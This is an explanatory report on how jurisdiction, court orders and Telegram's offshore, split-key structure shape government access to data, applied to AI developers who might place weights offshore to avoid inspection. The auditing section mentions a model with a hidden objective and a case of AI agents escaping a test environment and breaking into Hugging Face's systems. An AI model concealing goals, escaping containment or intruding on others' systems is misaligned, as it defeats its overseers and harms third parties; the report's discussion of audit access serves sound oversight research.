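# Offshore structures and legal data requests: what Telegram's record suggests about where AI developers place compute and model weights

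## What puts a company or its data within a government's reach?

Jurisdiction is a state's authority over people, property and conduct. It mostly follows territory, so a state governs what happens within its borders and its police have no authority beyond them. This is hard to apply to companies that deal in information, because a company can incorporate in one country, make its decisions in a second, store its data in a third and sell to customers in a fourth. Each of those governments then has some grounds for demanding answers from it. The messaging service Telegram, which spreads its companies, servers and encryption keys over several countries, has said that this forces governments to win court orders in each of them. A developer of highly capable AI models might hope to keep inspectors away in the same way. Whether it could depends first on which governments can compel a company to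 answer and what tools they have.

### Making, applying and enforcing law

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers because different rules govern each. A state prescribes when it makes law for persons, property or conduct, adjudicates when its courts or tribunals apply that law, and enforces when it uses its power to compel compliance. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes these definitions from an influential American summary of the law.

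French law sets a speed limit for everyone on French roads, and a French court can fine a visiting Spanish driver who breaks it. But once the driver is back in Spain, French officers have no authority to collect the fine there. France needs Spanish records to identify the driver and may also need Spain's help to get the money. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU targets cross-border ‘impunity’ for bad drivers*, the European Commission found that 40% of cross-border traffic offences went unpunished in 2019, either because nobody identified the driver or because nobody enforced payment. Under the remedy described in the European Parliament's *Road safety* announcement, the driver's home country must answer requests for information within a set time and, when asked, can take over the collection of an unpaid fine above 70 euros.

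A state's power to make rules reaches much further than its power to enforce them. It may regulate conduct abroad if it has a "genuine connection" to that conduct. International law has no rule for ranking rival claims, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*, so several states can lawfully regulate one company at once. But in the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* gives arresting a fugitive, seizing evidence and inspecting facilities as examples of enforcement. A government therefore needs the host state's consent to inspect a data centre abroad. Without such consent, it can normally enforce its rules only against people, property and business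 within its own reach, though lawyers still dispute whether it may order a company at home to fetch data from abroad.

### Five links between a company and a state

A company's domicile is the country under whose law it was set up, and incorporation there gives the company something like a nationality. States can regulate what their nationals do abroad. Ryngaert observes that a number of them use this power over locally incorporated firms, for instance by requiring those firms to check their foreign operations for human rights abuses. The domicile also keeps the company register and can strike a company off it. A small state that hosts little more than a company's registration may have little wish to use these powers.

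Some laws apply to a company because its managers run it from the country in question, even if it is registered elsewhere. The Transnational Litigation Blog primer gives the example of the US ban on bribing foreign officials, which covers companies organised under US law and also companies whose principal place of business is in the United States. A company registered in the Caribbean with its head office in New York would be covered. The place of management also matters in practice, because managers are the people who can carry out an order, and a head office usually has papers and bank accounts that a local court can reach.

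A state can send officers to seize or switch off servers on its territory. The location of servers is a weaker basis for regulating the company itself. In a 2013 bribery case, a US court did find jurisdiction merely because emails had passed through a server in the United States, but Ryngaert considers that kind of link problematic because the sender of an email can hardly foresee whose machines will carry it.

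A government can also reach a company through its staff and owners. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act binds US citizens and residents even when they work for a foreign firm. Authorities can question an engineer in the country where she lives, and an executive risks arrest in any country he visits. A court can freeze an owner's shares and houses even if the company is based in another country.

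Having customers in a country can be enough to put a company within its government's reach. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) advises online platforms that the EU's new rules on electronic evidence can apply to a company that offers services in the EU, even if it is not incorporated there and has no servers there. If the company has no establishment in the EU, the authorities send their order to its legal representative in a member state, according to the text that EU Monitor reproduces. A foreign company must appoint an authorised representative of this kind to answer to regulators, which gives the authorities someone to deal with in their own territory. The French police had no such person in the case of the speeding driver. A company that doesn't comply with such rules risks losing access to the market. Ryngaert describes EU data protection law in this way, as a condition that American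 technology companies have to meet if they want European customers.

A company can change its ties to a state on paper and still be within that state's reach. Some states, especially in financial regulation, claim jurisdiction over arrangements that have no business rationale and serve only to escape a legal duty. Ryngaert considers this ground of jurisdiction relatively rare and would not extend it to genuine dealings between foreigners who have no other tie to the regulating state.

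### How a government asks for data

A data request is an authority's demand that a company hand over stored information. Under US law, the government has to show more to obtain more revealing material. The table below draws on the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2022), a guide for foreign prosecutors.

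| Instrument | What it yields | Who approves it | What the authority must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Name, address, phone number or network address, session times, means of payment | An agency with statutory power, a grand jury or a trial court; usually no judge in advance | Relevance to the investigation |
| Court order for account records | Further records, such as logs of who wrote to whom and when, but no message content | A judge | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation |
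| Search warrant served on a provider | The content of messages and files | A judge | Probable cause |
| Physical search and seizure | Devices, servers and papers at a named place | A judge | Probable cause, with a description of the place and the items |
| Mutual legal assistance | Any of the above, in another country | The authorities of both states, and a local judge where local law requires one | Whatever the law of the country holding the evidence demands |

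Probable cause means trustworthy information that would lead a cautious person to expect evidence of a crime in a particular place. The statute still allows the government to get some stored content with a subpoena or court order if it first notifies the customer, but the Justice Department's guide lists only a warrant for content. The EU's electronic evidence rules also set different requirements for different types of data. A public prosecutor can order a company to produce subscriber data without a judge's approval, but orders for traffic and content data need that approval, according to eucrim's *E-evidence Regulation and Directive Published*.

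When the U.S. government serves a warrant on an online service, the company's employees find the material and send it over. The U.S. Code doesn't require an officer to be present. The government can also tell the company to preserve records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while it applies for the order it needs. Physical seizure is the one method that doesn't need the company's help, but a state can seize servers only on its own territory, and officers may be unable to read them if they are encrypted.

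Mutual legal assistance, the treaty procedure by which one state asks another to collect evidence for it, comes last in the table because it is the slowest route. It adds no power to compel disclosure. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a foreign request for data held by a US company goes to the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, which works with a US attorney's office, and a federal judge then reviews the request and authorises an order that the government can serve on the company. For message content, the conduct must be a crime in both countries. The R Street Institute (2018), a think tank, cites a presidential review group's 2013 estimate that requests took ten months on average, with some taking far longer. Also in 2013, the office concluded that it could not answer requests in time, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Criminal Division’s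 Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021), which attributes the growing delays to declining resources.

Those figures are old, and the EU has since given its members a way to bypass the procedure, so a company can no longer count on a ten-month delay between them. Since 18 August 2026, an authority in one member state (except Denmark) can order a provider in another to produce data within 10 days, or within 8 hours in an emergency, wherever the data is stored, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*.

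### Weights, training and compute

The AI models behind today's chatbots are networks of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the network processes enormous amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The final weights and the model's code are enough to run the model. The weights are stored as files, which anyone with access can copy.

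Most leading developers keep their models' weights to themselves and run the models for their customers. A customer's question travels to a data centre, where the model computes a reply to send back, so the customer never holds the weights. Other developers publish the weights, so that anyone with suitable machines can run the model themselves.

Compute here means specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Developers need it to train models and to answer every customer query. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few companies can afford. A frontier developer is one that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, though definitions vary. California's statute (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) uses a computing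 threshold and covers training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses performance and includes any system no more than a year behind the best.

### Finding a record and learning how a model behaves

Governments have begun to want more from these companies than customer records. In an inspection, a public authority uses legal power to examine a developer's documents, models or sites. An audit is an outside party's check on whether the developer meets stated rules or commitments. Brundage and colleagues divide auditing into verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as how much compute a training run used, and evaluation, which measures the characteristics of a system or company. They want auditors to see the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of compute and records of how the company makes decisions,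 and to interview staff.

For offshore structures, the main difference between a data request and an inspection of an AI model is that an inspection requires the developer's continuing cooperation. A data request seeks a record that already exists. An investigator who wants the phone number behind an account needs only one correct answer, and the company can give it without explaining anything. An inspector who wants to know whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon has to test the model, ask the engineers what the results mean, and come back when the model changes. Developers change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore propose periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring in between.

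Mutual legal assistance is poorly suited to inspecting AI models. A foreign authority that asks the U.S. Department of Justice for help has to name the offence under investigation and explain how the evidence relates to it. An inspector may not suspect any offence, and may not know what there is to find until she has spent some time examining the model.

The two kinds of demand overlap. A court can order a company to produce internal test results, training logs and emails, just as it can other records. The weights are also a record. A state that seized a copy and had the code and enough compute to run it could test the model without the developer's help. It would learn a good deal about that version, but little about the next one or about how the company decides what is safe to release.

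How much an examiner learns also depends on what the developer lets her see. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which auditors with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only send questions and read replies did not. The paper's own experiments had more mixed results. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals in measuring how differently a model treats two groups of people. Access to the internals was decisive in catching a developer who reports the model's response to a different input in place of the real one. That test used 1,500 small models built for the purpose, so it is only suggestive about frontier systems.

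Goyal and colleagues also describe a real case from 2026, in which autonomous agents built by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions, set beforehand, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from their report. These terms of access were enough to keep the inquiry narrow, without an offshore company or a foreign server.

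## How does Telegram's structure resist data requests?

Telegram uses offshore companies and foreign servers, and tells users that this arrangement protects their messages from governments. The brothers Pavel and Nikolai Durov launched the service in 2013, and it now has over a billion active users. In its FAQ, Telegram writes that its team left Russia because of local IT regulations, tried Berlin, London and Singapore, and now works from Dubai, but would move again if the rules there changed.

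### The companies and their representatives

Users deal with Telegram Messenger Inc., which the privacy policy calls "we". Parts of that policy appear in Too Long Didn't Read's *Privacy Policy* (2026). Telegram's *Standard Bot Privacy Policy* uses the same definition for the platform on which outside developers build automated accounts.

The parent company, Telegram Group Inc., is in the British Virgin Islands, as is Telegraph Inc., another company in the group. A third, Telegram FZ-LLC, is in Dubai. ConductAtlas' *International Data Transfers to BVI and Dubai Group Companies* includes a clause of the policy that allows Telegram Messenger Inc. to share users' personal data with all three to run, improve and support the service. The clause doesn't specify what work each company does. The developers are in Dubai, so Telegram FZ-LLC is probably their employer, but outsiders don't know which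 company owns the servers or holds the keys. Telegram also doesn't disclose its office addresses or the names of the entities that rent the offices. According to Surf Wiki, which copies Wikipedia's article, its stated reasons are to shelter the team from "unnecessary influence" and to protect users from government data requests.

Telegram has hired two outside firms as its authorised representatives in the EU. EDPO represents Telegram Messenger Inc. under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. European Digital Services Representative, in Brussels, deals with regulators under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and helps with orders to remove terrorist content. Neither firm's role is to help police identify an account's owner. The form on EDPO's *Telegram* page is only for individuals and data protection authorities, and EDPO doesn't answer requests outside the GDPR.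 Telegram warns in its *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* that it may not process other kinds of request sent to the Brussels firm.

Hiring the Brussels firm did give Telegram a national regulator. The Belgian authority supervises Telegram under the Digital Services Act because the company's representative is in Belgium, according to an official answer on the European Parliament's website.

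### The claim about several court orders

Telegram stores ordinary conversations, called cloud chats, on its own servers. It says in its FAQ that different legal entities in different jurisdictions control the data centres, and that it splits the decryption keys and never keeps the parts in the same place as the data. It says that "several court orders from different jurisdictions are required" therefore to force it to give up any data, a claim still in the FAQ in July 2026. According to Telegram, a government could obtain data only in a case serious enough to convince courts in several legal systems.

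Telegram promises less in its privacy policy. In the storage passage that ConductAtlas quotes, it says it keeps the encryption keys in several other data centres in different jurisdictions, so that local engineers and intruders can't get at the data. Encryption works well against them because they can't read a disk without the key. But a court can order someone who already has access to retrieve the data.

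The policy also contradicts the FAQ on the number of orders needed. According to the text in ConductAtlas' *Telegram Privacy Policy*, Telegram may disclose a user's IP address and phone number after receiving "a valid order" confirming that the user is a suspect in a criminal case. Since one order is enough for those details, the FAQ's claim about several orders can apply only to other data, chiefly messages and files.

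Telegram stores the data of people who signed up in the UK or the European Economic Area in one country, the Netherlands, according to a policy clause that appears in Zextras' *Telegram & Data Controllers*. Dutch police could seize the servers there but should be unable to read a German user's chats, because the keys are elsewhere.

### How split-key storage works

Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key, which is a long string of ones and zeros. Split-key storage keeps the encrypted data in one place and the parts of the key in other places. Telegram doesn't describe its exact method in the FAQ, but one standard method works as follows.

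For example, a computer can split the four-digit key 1011 into three parts. It picks two random four-digit strings, say 0110 and 1100, then calculates a third, 0001, so that combining all three gives back the key. To combine them, it counts the ones in each column and writes 1 if the count is odd or 0 if it is even, a rule known as exclusive or.

| | Digit 1 | Digit 2 | Digit 3 | Digit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
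| Part A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Part B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Part C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Key | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an operator stores the encrypted chats in the Netherlands and the parts of the key in Iceland, Japan and Brazil. Dutch police who seize the disks can't read them. Police in Iceland find 0110, a random string that reveals nothing about the key. If Iceland and Japan pool their parts, they get 1010, but the Brazilian part could be any of the 16 four-digit binary strings, and each would produce a different key. All 16 keys are therefore as likely as they were before the raids. A real key might have 256 binary digits, which leaves far too many possibilities for anyone to try.

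The protection depends on how the operator splits the key. If it cut 1011 into 10 and 11, anyone who seized one half would have only four keys left to try. The exclusive-or method has a different drawback, because the operator needs every part to open the data. A fire at one site could make everybody's messages unreadable. A careful operator would keep backups, but a government could seize those too.

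Separation works best when the site that stores the data never has to read it. Telegram's caches work this way. They are servers that keep copies of popular files close to the people who download them. According to Telegram's *FAQ for the Technically Inclined*, an outside firm supplies the caches in regions where Telegram doesn't want to place its own servers, and they can speed up downloads in places such as Turkey, India and Iran. The caches hold only public media from channels with more than 100,000 members. The files are encrypted, and only Telegram's main server and authorised apps can get the keys. Telegram has invested nothing in this equipment, so a government that interfered with a cache would slow down its own citizens' downloads without gaining leverage over the company.

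### Why one court may be enough

Private messages in cloud chats are different, because Telegram's system has to decrypt them. When a user logs in on a new phone, these chats appear immediately, even though the phone has never held a key to the old messages. Telegram's servers must therefore reassemble the key, decrypt the messages and send them to the phone over a newly encrypted connection, without approval from a judge in another country.

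Other features depend on readable text. Telegram's servers can search a user's old messages, and under the privacy policy its software may analyse cloud chats to stop spam and phishing. In its *End-to-End Encryption FAQ*, a manual for support volunteers, Telegram accepts that cloud chats are "theoretically accessible" and presents its distributed structure as the solution.

In comments published in Meduza's *Chats and punishment* (2025), former Telegram manager Anton Rosenberg said that Telegram encrypts both the data files and the disks, so a stolen disk would be useless to the thief. But he said Telegram holds both sets of keys, and the messages are readable in the running database. He had access to the messages because he worked on stopping spam. His account covers only the system he knew, but if it is right, splitting the keys did not prevent Telegram's own staff from accessing messages.

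A court with power over Telegram's operator could order it to retrieve a user's chats, as the system already does when the user logs in on a new phone. This takes only one order, so a government doesn't need to raid each place that stores part of a key. In the United States, the test would be whether the company has possession, custody or control of the data, wherever it is stored.

Telegram could reply that its team in Dubai can't retrieve chats in this way. The companies holding the parts of the key might release them only to software that serves a logged-in user, and refuse any request from staff. This is possible, but whoever can change the software could change what it releases. The companies would also have to be free to refuse instructions from their parent, Telegram Group Inc. If the parent can direct them all, having several companies adds little protection, because a court that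 can compel the parent can get the key through it.

The structure can still make a request harder. If the people who can retrieve the data are in Dubai, a foreign government may need help from the authorities there, who may not want to give it. The government would then face one difficult court rather than several. The structure also protects managers only while they stay out of other countries' reach, as Pavel Durov's arrest by French police in 2024 showed.

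Some governments can get users' chats without asking Telegram for them. A state that can make a phone company divert a user's login code could sign in as her and see her cloud chats, unless she has set an extra password. Telegram's support manual advises users to set one so that nobody can open their chats by "intercepting your SMS".

Secret chats avoid these problems because Telegram doesn't hold their keys. Each of the two phones keeps a secret number and sends the other a value calculated from it, which lets both calculate the same key. Telegram's server passes the values along but can't calculate the key from them. An order to Telegram therefore can't produce the messages, however many courts approve it, so investigators need one of the phones. This would also be true if Telegram had a single company and a single data centre.

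A secret chat has one weak point during setup, when a malicious server could swap in its own values and read the messages passing between the phones. To help users detect this, Telegram's apps let them compare a picture derived from the key. Secret chats are also less convenient, because they stay on the devices where they began and their history doesn't appear on a new phone. Telegram doesn't use secret chats by default, as The Moscow Times (2025) points out, so users who never turn them on rely on the protection of cloud chats.

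### The contractor in the data centres

Telegram's claim also assumes that different people control the different sites. In June 2025, the Russian investigative outlet IStories and OCCRP, an international network of investigative journalists, reported findings that cast doubt on this. According to OCCRP's later summary in *Russia Charges Telegram Founder Durov With Aiding Terrorism*, they found that Telegram relied on a businessman to manage network equipment that carried its users' messages, and that his companies in Russia had contracts to help the FSB, Russia's security service, with surveillance.

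The businessman, Vladimir Vedeneev, owns Global Network Management (GNM), a company in Antigua and Barbuda. GNM provided Telegram with more than 10,000 IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. IStories (2025) found in US court papers that Vedeneev had also served as Telegram's chief financial officer, and that half of GNM's employees were in Russia.

The court papers come from a dispute over stolen memory cards in Miami. From 2014, Telegram Messenger LLP signed a series of contracts for data storage and processing, and in February 2018 Global Network Management (GNM) took its place in them. GNM had ordered 448 servers for a Miami data centre, and after the second delivery it found 1,380 memory cards missing. It sued the data centre's operator, and in *Global Network Management, Ltd. v. CenturyLink Latin American Solutions, LLC* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for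 the Eleventh Circuit let one of its claims go ahead.

GNM told the court that the servers were its own and that they stored and processed its own data. The judges did not decide whether this was true, because at that stage they assume the plaintiff's allegations are true and ask only whether those allegations could support a claim.

The Miami contracts fit Telegram's account in one respect, since a separate company from another country took them over. But when the reports appeared in 2025, Telegram replied that it owned all its servers and that its own employees maintained them. IStories pointed out that the court files list the Miami servers as GNM's property. Vedeneev told the court that GNM installs "client equipment" for Telegram, which suggests but doesn't prove that Telegram owned it. GNM may have held the servers in its own name on Telegram's behalf.

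The lawsuit also shows why an offshore company can't avoid foreign courts altogether. GNM had valuable equipment in Florida, and when some of it disappeared, GNM needed a US court to make the data centre pay. GNM attached its contracts to the complaint, which put part of Telegram's structure on the public record.

One contractor may have worked at every site, which matters more for the claim about several courts. In an interview quoted by IStories (2026), Vedeneev said that GNM was present in all four of Telegram's data centres and provided all the communication channels, and that Telegram's own people had never been to the ones in Singapore and Miami. If he was right, a government with power over GNM could reach equipment in several countries through one company. It still couldn't read stored messages without the keys, and neither the reporting nor the court papers show that GNM had them.

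Telegram and GNM both deny that GNM had access to messages. Telegram told BBC News Russian that none of the dozens of service providers it contracts with can access its data or confidential infrastructure, according to Meduza. GNM said that it had no access to Telegram's data, encryption keys or message content and did not cooperate with Russian state agencies. It also said that Vedeneev never held an official post at Telegram and that documents calling him its chief financial officer were a formality.

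Telegram gave IStories a more detailed answer in May 2026. It said that only its own engineers manage and control its infrastructure, and that neither GNM nor Vedeneev has any connection to the FSB. It also said that Vedeneev's companies have provided no services since 2021 in the data centre that stores Russian and European users' information. This doesn't explain what GNM did there before 2021 or what it does in the other data centres now.

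The reporting doesn't show that Russian intelligence read anyone's messages through GNM. OCCRP itself said it knew of no evidence directly connecting Moscow to the company, according to The Washington Times (2025). Leonid Volkov of the Anti-Corruption Foundation, a Russian opposition group, called the IStories article sensationalist. He argued that the FSB doesn't need a secret way into the servers when Durov is willing to compromise with the Kremlin. Volkov offered no proof that Durov had handed over messages, but his argument applies to split keys, which can't protect users from an operator who chooses to cooperate.

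### What a network operator can see

There is better evidence for a different weakness. Each encrypted message starts with an unencrypted identifier, as OCCRP's *Telegram, the FSB, and the Man in the Middle* pointed out. GNM commissioned Symbolic Software to carry out a technical review of this and other claims, and the review later became public through a lawsuit in Switzerland. The firm's *On Our Telegram MTProto Review* (2026) explains that anyone who carries the traffic can read the identifier and use it to track a device.

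The identifier stayed the same when Symbolic Software restarted the app, changed networks or turned on a VPN, a service that hides a user's IP address from the sites she visits. Telegram says that the identifier changes regularly and doesn't reveal user information. Some connections do use a temporary identifier, which typically lasts 24 hours, but Symbolic Software found that an observer can link each one to the next. The firm considered the attribution to Russian intelligence speculative. It also found that the identifier alone doesn't show who is talking to whom, since an observer sees only the traffic between each user and Telegram's servers.

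Secret chats have the same identifier, so they hide what people write but not when their devices are active. A government can order an internet provider in its territory to record this traffic, if local law allows it. Splitting keys across several countries doesn't prevent this, because an observer can see that a device has sent a message without decrypting it.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anyone can read the code of Telegram's apps, so researchers can examine how a secret chat creates its keys. Telegram hasn't published its server code. Outsiders can't tell how many parts a cloud chat key has, which companies hold them or whether those companies could refuse an instruction from Dubai. They also can't tell whether staff still have the kind of access that Rosenberg described. They have only Telegram's word that its own engineers alone control the infrastructure, and only Vedeneev's word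 that GNM was in all four data centres.

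## What has Telegram handed over, and to whom?

A letter in a US court file shows what Telegram gives investigators when it decides to cooperate. Telegram wrote it on 4 September 2026 in reply to a court order under the Stored Communications Act, the US law on access to online records, as Cox reported in *Here's What Telegram Giving Data to the U.S. Government Looks Like* (2026). The letter concerns Mahmoud Al-Muhtadi, a Louisiana resident whom the US Justice Department accuses of taking part in the 7 October 2023 attack on Israel and lying on his visa application.

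### What the letter contains

Telegram identified the account by its user ID and gave the phone number and name attached to it, along with the time and IP address of the user's last login. According to VPNLab's *What Telegram hands US investigators, per a court letter* (2026), the letter includes no messages, contacts or lists of chats, and doesn't show whether investigators asked for any. The details it does include can be enough to identify someone, because a phone company can look up who holds the number and an internet provider can often tell which customer was using the IP address at the time.

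A legal statement fills most of the page. Telegram wrote that it was replying "voluntarily" and was "not conceding that we are subject to U.S. jurisdiction" for this request or any other. It added that the reply might be incomplete and that it was not committing to provide anything more.

Telegram also said that it generally needs a phone number to look up a user's private data. This could frustrate investigators who know only a username and want the phone number behind it. But a username or user ID may be enough if Telegram has already moderated the account, or if "additional logging could be enabled" after an official request. VPNLab takes this to mean that Telegram may start recording more about an account once a government asks about it. If so, a second request could produce data that didn't exist at the time of the first. It is unclear from the wording what Telegram would record, for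 how long, and whether it did so in this case.

### Why comply while denying any duty?

Telegram has good reasons to hand over the data and still deny that it had to. Giving a few identifiers in a terrorism case does it little harm, and refusing could be dangerous, since French police had arrested Pavel Durov two years earlier, partly because Telegram would not help with a child abuse investigation. Calling its reply voluntary keeps open the option of refusing next time. If Telegram instead accepted that a US order binds it, prosecutors could cite that in a later dispute, perhaps over a warrant for the content of messages, and other governments could ask why their orders don't bind it too.

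Telegram wrote that it wishes to cooperate with the authorities where this is consistent with the laws that apply to it, according to the Portuguese translation in Jornal 24 Horas' *Telegram repassa dados de usuários aos EUA após ordem judicial* (2026). It did not accept that US law applies to it.

This position is hard to reconcile with Telegram's privacy policy, which provides for disclosure after "a valid order". If the US court had no authority over Telegram, it is unclear what made its order valid. Telegram may treat such an order as evidence that a judge has looked at the case. Telegram also cannot settle the question of jurisdiction with a disclaimer in a letter, because a US court would decide it from the company's ties to the country. But investigators who have received the data they wanted have little reason to ask a court to decide.

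### From no user data to no user messages

For years, Telegram told users in its FAQ that it had disclosed "0 bytes of user data to third parties, including governments". In August 2018 it added a clause to its privacy policy under which it might disclose a user's IP address and phone number if a court order confirmed that the user was a terror suspect. Telegram said "So far, this has never happened" and promised to publish any disclosures in a twice-yearly report, according to The Moscow Times' *Telegram to Turn Over Terror Suspects’ Data Under New Privacy Policy* (2018).

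Durov attributed the clause to the GDPR, which had just come into force. He told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that Telegram had "no real privacy policy" before then (*Telegram CEO Defends New Privacy Policy, Says User Data Still Safe*), and he hoped that the possibility of disclosure would discourage terrorists from using the app. Russia was trying to block Telegram at the time because Durov had refused to hand over its encryption keys. Telegram's lawyer, Pavel Chikov, presented the clause as a more civilised arrangement: the authorities would bring a judicial request and receive an IP address and phone number, but no correspondence.

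Telegram seems to have gone beyond the clause while it was still in force. The German magazine Der Spiegel reported that the company had given Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office data on suspects in terrorism and child abuse cases, according to Android Central's *Telegram reportedly gives user data to German authorities*. The clause didn't cover child abuse, and Telegram still claimed in its FAQ that it had disclosed no user data. Der Spiegel also reported that Telegram more or less ignored requests in other criminal cases.

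In September 2024, a month after his arrest, Durov announced that Telegram would give IP addresses and phone numbers to the relevant authorities in response to valid legal requests (Stone, *Telegram will now provide user info to governments*, 2024). The clause is still in force and covers suspects in any criminal case if the crime also breaks Telegram's terms of service. *Telegram expands cooperation with authorities beyond the scope of terrorism* (Schneider, 2024) compares the old and new texts for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms. The terms forbid activities that are illegal "in the majority of countries", such as child abuse and the sale of drugs, firearms or forged documents, but the list ends in "etc", so it is not exhaustive.

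The new clause still leaves Telegram a lot of discretion. The company promises a legal analysis of each request, after which it "may" disclose the data, so it can decline even when the offence qualifies. An offence that only a few countries recognise, such as insulting a ruler, would presumably not qualify. The clause was still in the policy in June 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

Schneider found that the policy's list of changes still gave March 2024 as the latest update, and that users had to follow Durov's channel to learn about the new clause, although the policy promises to notify them of important changes. Telegram had also deleted its statement that it had never disclosed such data. The figures it released soon afterwards suggest that it did so because it had been disclosing data all year. This is a simpler explanation than Schneider's suggestion that the statement might have served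 as a warrant canary, which a company removes when it has received secret orders that it isn't allowed to mention.

Telegram's FAQ now makes a narrower claim, that it has disclosed "0 bytes of user messages". In 2025, its press office likewise said that Telegram had never handed over private messages to third parties, according to an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A phone number is user data but not a message, so the Al-Muhtadi letter would have contradicted the old wording but is consistent with the new one.

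### The figures

Telegram reports its disclosures through a bot, an automated account that answers users inside the app. The US figures for 2024 come from two 404 Media articles, *Telegram Confirms it Gave U.S. User Data to the Cops* (2024) and *Telegram Hands U.S. Authorities Data on Thousands of Users* (2025), and the worldwide numbers of users come from a third, *Telegram Gave Authorities Data on More than 20,000 Users*. Durov published the Brazilian figures and the first three Indian ones on his channel, and Dataconomy reported the rest of the Indian figures for 2024. The US and Indian figures for 2025 come from Shelton (2025), *Telegram’s surge in data-request compliance*, and the worldwide number of requests comes from *Telegram Shared Data On 22,000+ Users*.

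| Place | Period | Requests fulfilled | Users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | January–September 2024 | 14 | 108 |
| United States | All of 2024 | 900 | 2,253 |
| United States | January–March 2025 | 576 | 1,664 |
| India | January–March 2024 | 2,461 | Not reported |
| India | April–June 2024 | 2,151 | Not reported |
| India | July–September 2024 | 2,380 | Not reported |
| India | October–December 2024 | 7,649 | Not reported |
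| India | All of 2024 | 14,641 | 23,535 |
| India | January–March 2025 | Over 9,000 | Nearly 10,000 |
| Brazil | January–March 2024 | 75 | Not reported |
| Brazil | April–June 2024 | 63 | Not reported |
| Brazil | July–September 2024 | 65 | Not reported |
| Worldwide | January–March 2024 | Not reported | 5,826 |
| Worldwide | January–March 2025 | About 13,600 | 22,777 |

Subtracting the first US row from the second gives 886 requests in the last three months of 2024, after 14 in the previous nine. The Indian number more than tripled over the same period, from about 2,300 a quarter. The US number then fell by a third in early 2025. One possible explanation is that Telegram spent late 2024 answering a backlog of requests, but nobody has confirmed this.

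The press does not seem to have reported any worldwide total after March 2025. When Cox wrote about the Al-Muhtadi letter in October 2026, he still used the US total for 2024. The letter shows that Telegram was still answering at least some US requests in September 2026, but not how many.

### Did Telegram disclose nothing before the arrest?

Cox writes that Telegram "very rarely, if ever" provided data to the authorities before the arrest. This is about right for the United States and also for France, where Telegram answered 4 requests in the first quarter of 2024 and 668 a year later, according to *Telegram Shared Data On 22,000+ Users*.

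By Durov's count, Telegram fulfilled 4,612 Indian requests in the first half of 2024, before French police arrested him. Worldwide, it disclosed data on 5,826 users in the first quarter. Throughout this time, its privacy policy still contained the claim that disclosures had never happened. Read narrowly, the claim could have been true, because it referred to terror suspects. But then Telegram was disclosing data on thousands of people in cases that the policy didn't mention.

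The Record's *Telegram has disclosed criminal data to authorities for years, Durov says* quotes an October 2024 post in which Durov wrote of the policy change, "In reality, little has changed." He said that Telegram had long disclosed the IP addresses and phone numbers of dangerous criminals after a proper legal request, and that the new policy only unified its rules across countries. This could explain the Indian disclosures if Telegram had been applying different rules there, but he gave no details. He also had a reason to present Telegram as cooperative, because French investigators suspected it of not cooperating, and The Record could not verify his figures.

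Durov gave a different explanation for the rise in valid European requests. *Telegram revealed it shared U.S. user data with law enforcement* (Paganini, 2024) quotes him as writing that more EU authorities had begun to use the correct address, which the Digital Services Act requires. Telegram can't answer requests it never receives, so this may account for part of the increase. But Durov also said that the address had been public since early 2024, and the EU's rules can't explain why US numbers rose so sharply.

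US investigators had sought Telegram user data before the arrest. 404 Media found that in February 2024 a federal judge in California approved a search warrant for data on a Telegram account, apparently in a case about child abuse images. It isn't known whether Telegram complied. "Little has changed" fairly describes India up to September 2024, where the quarterly numbers were steady, but not the United States or France.

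### How reliable are the reports?

Telegram releases its transparency reports through a bot, not on a public web page. The bot requires a Telegram account and supplies figures only for the user's region, according to Bîzgă (2025), in *Telegram Transparency Report Highlights Rising Data Demands from Law Enforcement*.

Two researchers, one of them Etienne Maynier of Human Rights Watch, got around this by collecting reports from users in different countries and posting them online. The worldwide totals come from this collection, which Kovacs (2025), in *Telegram Shared Data of Thousands of Users After CEO’s Arrest*, found had no data for many countries, so the true totals may be higher. If the collection covers more countries for 2025 than for early 2024, some of the apparent growth comes from better coverage. That wouldn't affect comparisons within a single country, such as the American ones.

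The bot was also out of service in the weeks around the policy change of September 2024. 404 Media queried it on most days in that period and got only notices about maintenance or an update. The bot began working again in early October, around the time Durov published his own selection of figures, but Paganini still could not get the report.

When the bot works, it reports how many requests for an "IP address and/or phone number" Telegram fulfilled and how many users were affected. It doesn't separate phone numbers from IP addresses or break the requests down by crime. The count would exclude any disclosure of messages, so the reports can't confirm that Telegram has disclosed "0 bytes" of them. No outside body checks the figures. Court files can confirm individual disclosures, as in the Al-Muhtadi case, but only when a case reaches court and somebody files Telegram's reply.

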